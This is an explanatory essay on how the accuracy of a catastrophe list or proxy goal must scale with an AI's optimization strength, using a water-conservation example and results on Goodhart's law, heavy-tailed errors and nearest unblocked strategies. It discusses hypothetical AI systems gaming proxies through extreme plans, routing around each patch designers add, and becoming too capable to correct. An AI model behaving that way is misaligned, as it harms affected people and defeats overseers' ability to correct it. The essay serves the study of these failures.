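# How the value knowledge needed for safety scales with an AI's optimization strength

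## The question and how to measure its two sides

AI alignment studies how to build AI systems that behave as people actually want. Its central difficulty is that nobody can write down human values in full, so any goal a designer gives an AI leaves something out. One response is to tell the AI roughly which outcomes are catastrophic, forbid those, and let it pursue an ordinary goal among the remaining outcomes, without teaching it the rest of human values. Whether this is enough depends on how accurately the designer describes the catastrophes and how hard the AI searches for outcomes that score well on its goal. A description that is accurate enough for a weak search may fail for a strong one, and the open question is how much more accurate it has to become as the search gets stronger.

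### A running example

Suppose a regional government asks an AI to cut water use and scores it by the percentage fall in the volume that passes through the region's meters. The designers add a short list of forbidden outcomes: a household going without drinking water, a pollutant entering the supply, and a dam failing.

A weak search compares a few dozen plans of the kind a water company would think of and keeps the best. It will probably return leak repairs and higher prices for heavy users, which would cut water use by perhaps 20%. A very strong search covers many more plans, including stranger ones, and some of those score better. One plan might pay farms to switch to private wells, which have no meters, and so drain the aquifer that the next generation will need. Another might drive the largest employers out of business, so that a third of the population moves away. In the most extreme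 case, a plan that left the region with no inhabitants would score 100%, and no household would lack drinking water. None of these plans breaks a rule on the list, but the designers would have forbidden them all if they had thought of them.

Such cases are common in the research literature. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and whose reward depends on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. *Mild optimization*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, gives a simpler case in which an AI told to paint one car pink could paint the car and stop, or could fill galaxies with pink cars. The two versions differ only in how intensely the AI pursues the same order.

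The *true values* are what the designers, or humanity, actually care about, whether or not anyone can write it down. The *proxy* is the written or learned goal that the AI optimizes in their place, here the meter readings together with the list. The *catastrophe boundary* is the part of the target that separates forbidden, catastrophic outcomes from permitted ones. A *missed catastrophe* is a catastrophic outcome that the boundary permits, such as the drained aquifer. The opposite mistake, forbidding something harmless, rules out some useful plans.

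Marklund and colleagues count a result as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold. They set that threshold at or below what they call the contemporary value, which is roughly how well things stand before anyone deploys the AI. A water plan that saves nothing is therefore a failure but not a catastrophe, because the region carries on as before.

### Why a thin boundary appeals

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes minimalist alignment, which ties AI to some plausible scheme of human value and avoids unsafe outcomes, from maximalist alignment, which seeks the correct or best scheme. The most minimal version is a short list of catastrophes to avoid. Gabriel thinks people may eventually need more, because a safe system can still be far from what they truly want. But such a list has two advantages as a first target.

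One is agreement. Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that people reach reasonable agreement about existing evils more easily than about an ideal good. Research on criminal law provides some evidence for this. In *Concordance & Conflict in Intuitions of Justice*, Robinson and Kurzban found that people across demographic groups and cultures share intuitions about physical aggression, taking without consent and deception in transactions. But two studies in *Disagreements about Justice* (2013) suggest that this agreement breaks down as the facts of a case move further from these core wrongs. Critics add that the method for identifying the core wrongs deliberately leaves out the factors that make cultures differ over what counts as murder or theft.

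Judgments about AI show a similar pattern. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The raters disagreed most about prompts in the middle-to-high range of harm, and less about the extremes. The evidence on extreme harm is thin, however. By design, only about 3% of the prompts, four or five of them, came from the two highest of eleven harm levels. The study also gave raters an example for each end of the scale, which would tend to pull ratings together there. A designer has to draw a boundary somewhere, and it will usually run through the region where people disagree. The designer can move the boundary to forbid the contested cases too, but that also rules out useful plans.

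The other attraction of naming only the catastrophic outcomes is that it takes much less information than ranking every outcome. Suppose a water plan can lead to 1,000 kinds of outcome, of which ten are catastrophic. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten from 1,000, so naming the right ten takes about 78 bits. Ranking all 1,000 from best to worst takes about 8,500 bits, more than a hundred times as much. But this calculation assumes that someone has already sorted the world into 1,000 kinds of outcome and that the AI sorts it in the same way. The first assumption fails for the plan that empties the region, which gets through because nobody had made a category for it.

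### Optimization strength

Comparing the strength of two searches requires a unit. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring it in bits, based on the fraction of possible outcomes that rank at least as high in the optimizer's preferences as the one it achieved. Optimization power is the base-2 logarithm of the inverse of that fraction. Reaching the second best of eight equally likely outcomes is 2 bits, because two outcomes in eight are at least that good. If only one outcome in a million is at least as good as the one achieved, the optimization power is 19.9 bits.

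The same arithmetic works for plans. The *base distribution* is the range of actions or plans that a system would produce before any optimization, for example by imitating experienced water managers. When the base is a trained model, researchers usually call it the *reference policy*. *Optimization strength* is how far a system narrows this base toward high-scoring options. If it keeps only the top fraction q, the strength is log₂(1/q) bits. Each bit halves the fraction kept, so 1 bit keeps the top half, 4 bits the top sixteenth, and 10 bits the top 1/1,024. A *quantilizer* picks at random from the top fraction, while a *maximizer* always takes the option with the highest expected score.

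Language-model developers often use another selection method, called best-of-n. The model produces n samples, a scoring function ranks them, and the top one becomes the answer. The best of 16 samples lands in the top sixteenth of the base distribution only about 64% of the time, so best-of-n does not select an exact top fraction. A more general measure of strength is therefore useful, and the standard one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between an option's probability after selection and its probability before, with each option weighted by its probability after selection. Under top-fraction selection, every surviving option becomes 1/q times as likely, so the KL divergence is exactly log(1/q) and the two measures give the same value.

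For best-of-n the calculation is short. Give each option a rank u between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), so that before selection all ranks are equally likely. The best of n samples falls below rank u only if all n samples do, which has probability uⁿ, so its probability density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹), or ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. For the best of n samples, the average of ln u is −1/n. The result is

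KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16, this gives 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 2.65 bits. For n = 1,000, it gives 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats, or 8.52 bits. Keeping only the top 1/n of the distribution would give 4 bits for n = 16 and 9.97 bits for n = 1,000. Going from 16 samples to 1,000 takes more than sixty times the computation and adds fewer than 6 bits.

This formula is only an upper bound, although many papers have treated it as an exact equality. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved the bound and gave a counterexample to equality, a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Drawing more samples can only make the better output more certain, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The error is small when each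 output is very improbable, as with long texts or detailed plans. If no output has a probability above one in a billion, for example, the formula for n = 1,000 is off by at most 0.002 nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) also gives the formula as a bound.

All of these numbers measure selection from a particular base, and the same number of bits means different things for different bases. Ten bits of selection from random sequences of valve settings will most likely return something useless, while ten bits from experienced managers' plans will return the sort of plan they produce once in a thousand attempts. The base also determines how many bits it takes to reach the dangerous plans. Suppose the plans that drain the aquifer score higher than all others. If they make up one in a million of the managers' plans, a selector needs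 about 20 bits before it returns only those plans. If the base is instead a model whose earlier training already favoured low meter readings, and one in four of its plans drains the aquifer, 2 bits are enough. Yudkowsky makes a related point about human judges, to whom an "obvious" solution seems to take no optimization, though a chimpanzee might never find it.

Bits also don't measure how much better the result is. *How to measure optimisation power*, a short post on the same forum, points out that a solution could be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. A strong search is dangerous only if the options it reaches are bad. Gabriel warns that the optimum of a proxy that is almost right could still be disastrous. Strong selection can reach unusual outcomes where the usual link between proxy and true values no longer holds, an effect known as extremal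 Goodhart.

### Value knowledge

The other side of the relation is *value knowledge*, the information the target contains about the true values. Researchers measure it in three ways.

Marklund and colleagues measure value knowledge in bits, using the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy reward. This is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They also show that if the designer sends the AI a message of k bits and the AI builds its proxy from that message alone, k must be at least the mutual information. A proxy that holds a million bits about human values therefore needs a message of at least a million bits, whether the message is computer code, a written constitution or a set of human choices.

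In practice the message is often a set of labelled comparisons. An annotator sees two responses and marks the better one, and developers train a reward model to predict such choices. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) includes both sides of the question in one model, measuring value knowledge by the number of comparisons, M, and optimization strength by a KL budget, K. Its largest data set had 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a large reward model in place of human annotators. Each label picks one of two options and so carries at most one bit, which limits the whole set to 300,000 bits, less than 40 kilobytes.

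The remaining measure is the share of cases that the target gets wrong. *Soft Optimization Makes the Value Target Bigger* (Gillen, 2023) uses a related measure, an upper limit on the proxy's average error over policies drawn from the base distribution. The simplest way to estimate such an error is to hold back some labelled cases and test the proxy on them. Limits that come from theory alone can be loose. Gillen cites a limit of about 16% for a handwritten-digit classifier whose true error rate is nearer 1.8%. Gillen proposes setting the optimization strength according to the limit, so that a system with a less reliable target searches less hard.

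The three measures can give different results. A thousand comparisons between pricing schemes may add hundreds of bits but none about aquifers. An error share can also mislead. Suppose two boundaries each misjudge five of 1,000 ordinary water plans. One wrongly forbids five leak repairs, and the other wrongly permits five ways to drain the aquifer. Both have an error of 0.5%, but only the second is dangerous. Safety therefore depends on the share of missed catastrophes and, to a great extent, on where they rank by score.

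### Extinction-level Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Extinction Risks from AI*, by Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, formulates an extreme form of it, extinction-level Goodhart's law: virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, will end in human extinction. The paper calls this the *weak version* because it concerns only the limit of extreme optimization, and takes no position on whether it is true. "Virtually" allows for exceptions, such as the goal of shutting down at once, or a perfect specification of human values, if anyone could produce one.

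There is also a *uniform version*, in which a single amount of optimization is dangerous for every goal. In the weak version, every goal has a dangerous amount, but that amount may differ from goal to goal, so a careless target might turn deadly at 15 bits and a careful one at 5,000. Similarly, every rope may have a load that breaks it without there being one load that breaks every rope. If there were only finitely many ropes, the load that breaks the strongest would break them all, but if there is no limit on how strong a rope can be, there may be no such load. If only the weak version holds, better value knowledge might keep raising the safe level of optimization. If the uniform version holds, then beyond some level better value knowledge doesn't help unless it leads to one of the rare exceptions.

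The water authority cannot determine from either version whether its list is good enough for its AI. Answering that question requires a *quantitative version*, which relates how good or bad the outcome is to the quality of the goal specification and the strength of the optimization. For a given target, one would want to know at least three thresholds: where further optimization starts to make the outcome worse, where the outcome becomes worse than with no optimization, and where it becomes catastrophic. The same scheme works for catastrophes short of extinction, such as the ruin of the region.

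Someone could accept the weak version and still think that AI poses no real danger. The simplest reason is that the dangerous amount of optimization may be out of reach in practice, which *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, a series of posts that accompanies the paper, also mentions. Designers may also choose goals that do not call for unlimited optimization, such as following a rule. Finally, trial and error may suffice. Designers could raise the strength step by step, stop when results get worse, repair the boundary and continue. This works only if the trouble becomes visible well before the catastrophic threshold, but in the water example a draining aquifer would first appear in the meter readings as a success.

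## How stronger selection finds the errors in a target

Suppose the water authority's score is unbiased, so that its errors average to zero over all the plans it might rate. The plan with the best score will still usually be worse than its score, and the shortfall grows with the number of plans the AI compares.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens in any decision that ranks options by imperfect estimates. Suppose three options all have a true value of zero, and an analyst estimates each one with an independent error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the analyst chooses the option with the highest estimate, which is also the one with the highest error. That error averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average. With 30 options, the average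 shortfall is about 2, according to a passage from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook quoted in the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ more, because estimation errors seldom make a much worse option look best. In a correction to their article, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the average disappointment at 0.54 when the three true values are one standard deviation of the error apart, and at 0.07 when they are three apart. The original article had understated these figures as 0.22 and 0.00.

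The effect is stronger when some estimates are noisier than others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an online reference entry on AI alignment, describes five actions worth $10 each, estimated with errors of about $2, and five actions that each lose $20, estimated with errors of about $100. The highest estimate among the good five will be around $12. At least one of the bad five will have a higher estimate about 90% of the time, so the agent usually picks a harmful action. Leak repairs resemble the good five because engineers know from long experience what they save, but nobody has that experience with the strange plans.

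The same effect occurs when an AI system proposes changes to itself, tests them and keeps the one that scores best. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that does harm of size e, measured by a test whose error also has a standard deviation of e. The change looks beneficial only if the error exceeds e. That happens about 16% of the time, and the error then averages 1.53e. In those cases the system accepts the change and records a gain of about 0.53e on average, when the change actually caused a loss of e.

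### Goodhart's curse

In Smith and Winkler's setting, the decision-maker knows what counts as valuable but estimates it badly, so more data would shrink the errors. Yudkowsky coined the term *Goodhart's curse* for the case where the definition of value is itself wrong. According to Arbital, a powerful agent that optimizes a proxy U in place of the true values V will tend to seek out the places where U exceeds V. This happens even without ill will, because the agent looks for options with high U, and upward errors are over-represented among them.

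Learning more about the world does not remove errors of this kind. Arbital distinguishes the true values, the formal target that the designers write down, and the AI's current estimate of that target. As the AI learns, its estimate converges on the formal target, but nothing moves the formal target toward the true values. If the authority has defined success as a fall in metered volume, an AI that studies the region's wells will only become more certain that moving farms onto private wells counts as success.

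According to the entry, nobody had yet convincingly written out the exact conditions for the curse. It gives one example where strong selection on a proxy still helps and one where it fails. If two quantities follow a joint bell curve and are positively correlated, selecting hard on one keeps raising the other, though by less than a naive reading of the score would suggest. But an AI that maximizes smiles as a proxy for happiness might fill space with microscopic smiley faces that contain no happiness.

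### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, treat these as two separate effects. (They also describe causal and adversarial versions, which involve interventions and other agents.) They model *regressional Goodhart* with a measure that equals the goal plus normally distributed noise. A high measurement then usually reflects both a high goal value and lucky noise, so the goal value is usually lower than the measurement. This is the optimizer's curse again, and it affects every inexact measure.

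A model that is too simple can cause *extremal Goodhart*, in which the usual link between a measure and the goal it stands for breaks down at unusual outcomes. For example, a straight line may fit a curve well within the range of the data and badly outside it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case of this type. Its predictive model is accurate, stable and calibrated on data from randomized treatment, but the treatment it recommends achieves nothing. The promised benefit comes entirely from a region with little data.

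The other way stronger selection finds errors is through a change of regime, in which the relation between the measure and the goal changes. Manheim and Garrabrant write the goal as M + x when the measure M is at or below some level a, and as M + y when it is above a. Their example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance, so the usual relation between measured speed and damage no longer holds. For the water authority, x might be close to zero, because a plan that cuts metered use by 20% saves about that much water. Above perhaps 50%, the only plans left may be ones that move the water or the people somewhere else, which would make y very negative.

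Stronger selection can raise the true value at first and lower it only later. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, an early forum post on this classification, uses a score that can be any whole number from 0 to 1,000 with equal probability. The true value equals the score, except that a score of 1,000 has a true value of 0. The correlation between the two is 0.994. A random pick has an average true value of 499, and a random pick from the top 45 scores, which is about 4.5 bits of selection, averages 956. Selecting more strongly than that lowers the average to about 750 for the top four scores, 500 for the top two, and 0 for the top one.

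Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write that such a change often comes "with little or no warning", because the proxy may look sound while optimization is weak. In this example, a designer who raised the strength in small steps up to 4 bits would see only gains. Checking 100 options at random would find the bad one only 10% of the time.

### Normal errors

The mathematics is simplest when everything follows a bell curve. Let the true value V have mean 0 and variance 1, let the error have mean 0 and variance s², and let the score be U = V + error. Assume also that the error is independent of V, so that good and bad plans are equally likely to get a flattering error. The variance of U is then 1 + s². The covariance of U and V is 1, because V is the only part they share. For jointly normal variables, the expected value of one given the other lies on a straight line whose slope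 is the covariance divided by the variance, so

E[V | U = u] = u/(1 + s²).

With s = 1, half of any score is error on average. An option that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2, so anyone who took the score literally would be greatly disappointed. But an option that scores 6 has an expected true value of 3, so more selection still helps.

At 10 bits, selecting with this proxy gives an average true value of 2.39, compared with 3.37 for a perfect proxy. The ratio, 0.71, equals the correlation between score and true value and is the same at every selection strength. A less accurate target therefore makes the search less effective but never harmful. Searching harder can make up for poor accuracy. The average score of the selected options grows roughly with the square root of the number of bits, so a proxy with half the correlation needs about four times as many bits to reach the same average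 true value.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) also assume that error and true value are independent, and they model optimization as keeping every option whose score exceeds a threshold. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger technical sense) and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value of the options kept falls back to the average over all options as the threshold rises. If instead the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

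This has little to do with average accuracy, as a numerical example shows. Suppose a score is exactly right for 99 plans in 100. For the remaining plan it is too high by at least 1, and the excess is greater than y with probability 1/y³. The average error is only 0.015, and the correlation between score and true value is 0.985. For the normal error with s = 1, the average size of the error is 0.80 and the correlation is 0.71. True values follow the same bell curve in both cases. The table gives the average true value of the plans that selection keeps.

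| Selection (bits) | Normal error, correlation 0.71 | Rare large errors, correlation 0.985 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 1.59 | 2.15 |
| 8 | 2.10 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 2.39 | 2.18 |
| 15 | 2.99 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 3.51 | 0.14 |

The target with rare errors is better for weak searches but nearly worthless for strong ones. At 20 bits, a plan needs a score of about 22 to be selected. Almost no plan has a true value that high, but about one in a million has an error that large, so nearly all the selected plans have ordinary true values and huge errors. With the other target, whose errors are normally distributed, an error that large is so improbable that a high score most likely comes from a good plan with a moderate error in its favor. A designer who chose the target with the smaller average error would choose the worse one for any search stronger than about 10 bits.

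Exponential tails are the borderline case. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that when the goal has an upper limit and the error is exponentially distributed, the expected goal rises to a plateau.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) checked the pattern in simulations of best-of-n selection. With normal errors, more samples always helped. The heavy-tailed errors came from Student's t distributions, whose tails get lighter as the degrees-of-freedom parameter rises. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the true value eventually fell as samples increased, at all six correlation levels tested. Ten degrees of freedom was borderline, and thirty produced no downturn in the range tested. Higher correlation made the downturn later and milder but did not remove it.

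It is harder to say in general how much accuracy a given strength of selection requires. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for a bounded goal with power-law error, where the probability of an error falls as a fixed power of its size. If the target's correlation with the goal is ρ, keeping a fraction of the options smaller than about √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. A designer can therefore keep as little as roughly the top half with a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% with 0.99, but needs 0.99995 to keep only the top 1%. When the correlation is nearly perfect, it can fall short of 1 by about half the square of the fraction kept. Each additional bit of selection halves that fraction and so cuts the permitted shortfall to a quarter, and 10 bits require a correlation of about 0.9999995.

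Some cases are less demanding. For the rare large errors in the table, selection would stop at about 2.5 bits under the rule, but the average true value peaks near 8 bits. When the goal also follows a power law, the downturn comes later still, and if the goal has the heavier tail, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the score becomes an excellent guide at the extreme. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) concludes from these results that the thickness of the error's tail relative to the goal's matters most.

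### When errors depend on the true value

If errors are independent of true values, selection cannot push the expected true value below the average it started from. To survive a threshold t, a plan with true value v needs an error of at least t − v. A better plan needs a smaller error, so its chance of surviving is at least as high as a worse plan's. The "catastrophic" in Kwa and colleagues' title means only that the search ends up no better than no search. Selection can make the expected true value far worse than the starting average only if errors are linked to true values.

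In the water example they clearly are. A score of percentage savings cannot exceed 100, so it can be enormously too high only if the plan is enormously bad, like the one that empties the region. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make the general point, which they call somewhat speculative, that if the measure has no long upper tail, the upper tail of the error is essentially the lower tail of the true values.

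Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and define regimes by what happens as selection becomes extreme. In the *benign* regime, the correlation between the score and the goal among the top options goes to zero, but the goal's expected value still rises to its maximum. In the *weak* regime, the expected value stays below some level short of the maximum, and in the *strong* regime it falls to its minimum.

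Which regime applies depends on the tails and on how the error is linked to the goal. If goal and error are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the expected goal rises linearly with the selection threshold. The correlation between goal and error changes only the slope, so a designer who sees gains from weak selection can expect them to continue. In their strong case, the goal is exponentially distributed and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the goal is low. The expected goal then shrinks toward zero as the threshold rises, and it shrinks faster when the error has a lighter tail. Doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter when the error's shape parameter is 3, and to a sixteenth when the parameter is 5, which gives a lighter tail. Tail thickness alone is therefore not enough to rank two targets by safety.

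Even when a proxy's errors have light tails, stronger selection can stop raising the true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is exactly right for every option whose true value lies more than one standard deviation from the average, and has a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4 for the options in between. A very high score could come from an exceptional option or from a mediocre one with a large positive error, and the second is far more likely. They put the limit of the expected true value at 0. The correct limit is 1, because the best of the mediocre options need the smallest errors to score that high. A perfect proxy would reach that level with about 1.4 bits of selection. If the same error applied to all options, the proxy would be less accurate for the best and worst ones, but the expected true value would rise without limit.

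El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the result can be arbitrarily bad. In their construction, the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, so neither statistic distinguishes good options from bad ones. The error differs only in its tail, which is slightly thicker for worse options. As selection increases, the worst options make up more of the top scores, and the expected value of the goal falls toward minus infinity.

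*Whether or Where?* also simulates errors whose size varies from option to option. In the worst case, best-of-n did worse than picking at random. One of the failing proxies had a rank accuracy of 0.828, which would look fairly good in an ordinary test.

This does not require infinite tails. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a prompt. Two ordinary answers, with true acceptability 0.9 and 0.6, each have a probability of 49%, and a "hack" with acceptability 0.4 has a probability of 2%. The proxy scores the three answers 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, respectively. Without selection, the average acceptability is 0.74. Gradually shifting probability toward higher scores first raises the average to about 0.86, because the better ordinary answer displaces the worse one. Shifting further lowers it toward 0.4, because the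 hack scores 0.02 higher than the better ordinary answer and eventually takes nearly all the probability.

The system's own effects on the world can also link error to value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 candidate settings, the measured score had a correlation of 0.8 with users' real satisfaction. But the setting with the highest measured score produced a real satisfaction of only 986, while the best available setting produced 56,539. They do not consider such a simple model compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows how a feedback loop can create the error that selection then favors.

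### Can an agent discount its own errors?

An agent that knows about the optimizer's curse could correct for it with Bayes' rule, as Smith and Winkler propose. The agent starts with a prior, which is a distribution of the true values that seem plausible before the analysis. It combines the prior with each estimate, weighted by the estimate's known accuracy, and ranks the options by the resulting expected values. In the normal case with s = 1, this means halving every score. The agent then expects 2 from an option that scores 4, and on average it gets 2.

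Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so here the agent makes the same choice but is no longer disappointed by the result. The choice changes when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose water plans have saved 10% on average in the past, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Leak repairs score 20%, with a typical error of 2 points, and a novel plan scores 40%, with a typical error of 20 points. Bayes' rule lowers the estimates to 18.6% for leak repairs and 11.8% for the novel plan, so the agent repairs the leaks. An agent can handle even heavy-tailed errors if it knows their distribution exactly. With the rare large errors in the table, it would treat a score of 22 as almost certainly a mistake and prefer a plan that scores about 3.

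All of this requires the right model of the errors. If the agent has the correct variance for those rare errors but assumes they follow a bell curve, it will discount every score by 3%. It will then expect a true value of about 21 from a plan that scores 22, when the correct expectation is about 0.2. Ordinary testing would probably not expose the mistake. Among 1,000 randomly chosen plans, about ten would have an error, and there is only about an 8% chance that any of these errors would exceed 5.

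In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Demski withdrew the claim that Bayesian estimates fully beat even regressional Goodhart. Demski and Garrabrant had suggested that such estimates deal with it as long as one of the agent's hypotheses is true, a condition known as realizability. Protection against regressional Goodhart comes mostly from calibration, which means that estimates are neither too high nor too low on average at any level. Bayesian updating guarantees calibration only under realizability, and an agent much smaller than the world it models cannot count on that. Calibration also comes from experience, so it offers little protection at extreme scores that the agent has rarely encountered.

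An agent might instead spread its belief over many candidate versions of human values and maximize the average. Demski objects that if the correct version has less than half the weight, an option could be as bad as possible by that version and still win by scoring well on the others. The researcher Stuart Armstrong, who had defended this Bayesian approach, replied that the objection holds only if value is roughly proportional to resources. If the agent knows that losing any one key ingredient of human life is a steep loss, it has a strong reason not to sacrifice one. The two agreed that such information helps and left open whether it is enough. But the knowledge that certain losses are steep is itself value knowledge. It is much of what a catastrophe boundary is supposed to contain, and the designers have to supply it before the search begins.

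An AI may also lose its uncertainty about what its target implies while the target is still wrong. Arbital describes a hypothetical AI whose formal target defines human values by reference to human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats people's objections as evidence about the target and stays cautious. Later it scans a brain in detail and becomes certain that the target implies giving everyone heroin. It then learns nothing new about the target when people shout "stop", even though the target was wrong from the beginning.

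A designer therefore has to test a target with as much selection as the system will use. To see what 20 bits of selection would return, testers have to generate about a million plans and examine the few that score highest, because random checks would almost never include them.

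## How a list of forbidden outcomes fails under search

When designers add a list of forbidden outcomes to a goal, the AI has to find the highest-scoring plan that breaks no rule. The designers can add another rule whenever they learn of a bad plan. How much protection this gives depends on how harmful the highest-scoring plan still allowed is.

### The best permitted plan is usually next to the boundary

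Suppose the water authority hears of the plan to move farms onto private wells and adds a rule to protect the aquifer. Rain replaces 100 million cubic meters of the aquifer's water each year, so pumping more than that slowly drains it. The authority's hydrologists overestimate this figure, and the rule allows 105 million. Every cubic meter that farms take from a well instead of a metered pipe improves the score, so the highest-scoring permitted plan pumps exactly 105 million.

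The same thing happens with any score that an AI can keep improving by doing a little more of something. A plan that could still improve without breaking a rule is not yet the best plan, so the search ends only where a rule or a physical limit blocks every improvement. An exception is a goal whose peak lies inside the permitted region, such as getting as close as possible to a 20% cut.

A weaker search runs into the error less often. If the permitted plans in the base distribution are spread evenly between 0 and 105 million cubic meters, and the score rises with pumping, about 4.8% of these plans pump too much. Each bit of selection doubles that share among the remaining plans, and from about 4.4 bits onward all of them drain the aquifer. Halving the error in the rule delays this by only about one bit.

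How much harm a small error does depends on how quickly things get worse beyond the true boundary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proves that if the proxy and the true values never differ by more than ε for any policy the AI could choose, maximizing the proxy loses at most 2ε of true value compared with the best policy. This is because the proxy can overrate the chosen policy by ε and underrate the best one by ε. Pumping 5% too much is close to this case, since a little extra pumping does only a little harm each year. But if a dam bursts at a certain water level, a rule that lets the water rise half a meter too high floods the valley, so a small error in the rule causes a large error in value.

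### Nearest unblocked strategies

The aquifer rule at least limits the right quantity. But an AI can often get around a rule altogether and reach the same result another way. According to Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, when designers penalize the plan an AI ranks highest, its next choice may be the most similar plan that avoids the penalty. If the authority forbids private wells, the AI could have farms draw river water through a canal without a meter. If the authority then forbids every unmetered source in the region, the AI could pay the farms to move just across the border and pump from the same aquifer there. All three plans score well because the water no longer passes through the region's meters.

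Arbital's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps with chores. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for that. It then turns to cocaine, to a new unlisted drug, to paying other people to administer heroin, and finally to an advertising campaign for voluntary use. Once the programmers have patched the last of these, it goes back to chores and all seems well. Later, when it is too capable for anyone to edit against its will, it discovers it can alter people's brains directly. The quiet period was not evidence of safety, because the programmers had blocked only the bad options the AI could think of at the time.

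The entry names three preconditions for this failure. First, the AI has to search for whatever achieves its goal, so that a plan similar to a blocked one can succeed for the same reason. Second, the range of options has to be too rich for anyone to check every plan similar to a forbidden one. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, a designer can forbid the center square and be certain that no other square is nearly equivalent. Third, the AI must lack a complete criterion of value for the domain. A chess program has one, because the rules define what counts as a win, so it doesn't need endless patches.

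The designers might try to replace all the patches with a single instruction to avoid low-value versions of the goal. According to Arbital, such an instruction works only if the AI already has a full concept of low value, which is the knowledge the designers hoped to leave out.

A patch also rarely brings the AI back to the ordinary plan its designers had in mind. *Edge instantiation*, an entry on the same group of problems, explains that the maximum of most goals lies at an extreme edge of the possible solutions. It credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with observing that maximizing some aspects of a solution tends to push the unconstrained aspects to extreme values. In its example, an AI told to fill a cauldron floods the workplace. When the designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, the new maximum is another extreme plan. The AI uses its 50 kilograms to build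 other agents, which build more agents, and the workplace floods again.

In a comment on the Arbital entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that maximizing a goal minus a list of exceptions looks doomed. He concluded that sensible developers would not build such systems, and that the problem counts against one kind of design more than against AI in general. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano's preferred alternative, an AI that acts on human approval, would probably also end up maximizing something over a rich set of options. Both expect patches to fail in an AI that contains a strong search, but they disagree about whether capable AI has to contain one.

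### When the omitted things must suffer

Beyond these examples, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives general conditions under which an incomplete goal always leads to a bad outcome.

In their model, a state of the world consists of L numbers, one for each thing that people value. The true utility U rises with each number. A cost C also rises with each number, and only states with C ≤ 0 are possible, so the L things compete for the same resources. Each number has a lowest possible value. The designers give the AI a proxy that depends on only J of the numbers, where J < L. The AI changes the world step by step, always staying within the possible states, until the proxy is as high as possible.

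If this process settles in a final state, everything omitted from the proxy is at its lowest possible value there. Suppose an omitted thing were still above its minimum. The AI could reduce it slightly, which would free some resources and leave the proxy unchanged. It could then raise the score by using those resources on one of the J things in the proxy, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommendation system whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose that none of the four can fall below zero, and that revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a utility of 16. As the AI shifts resources toward revenue and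 engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. A proxy made of any other two of the four would also end at about 14.1.

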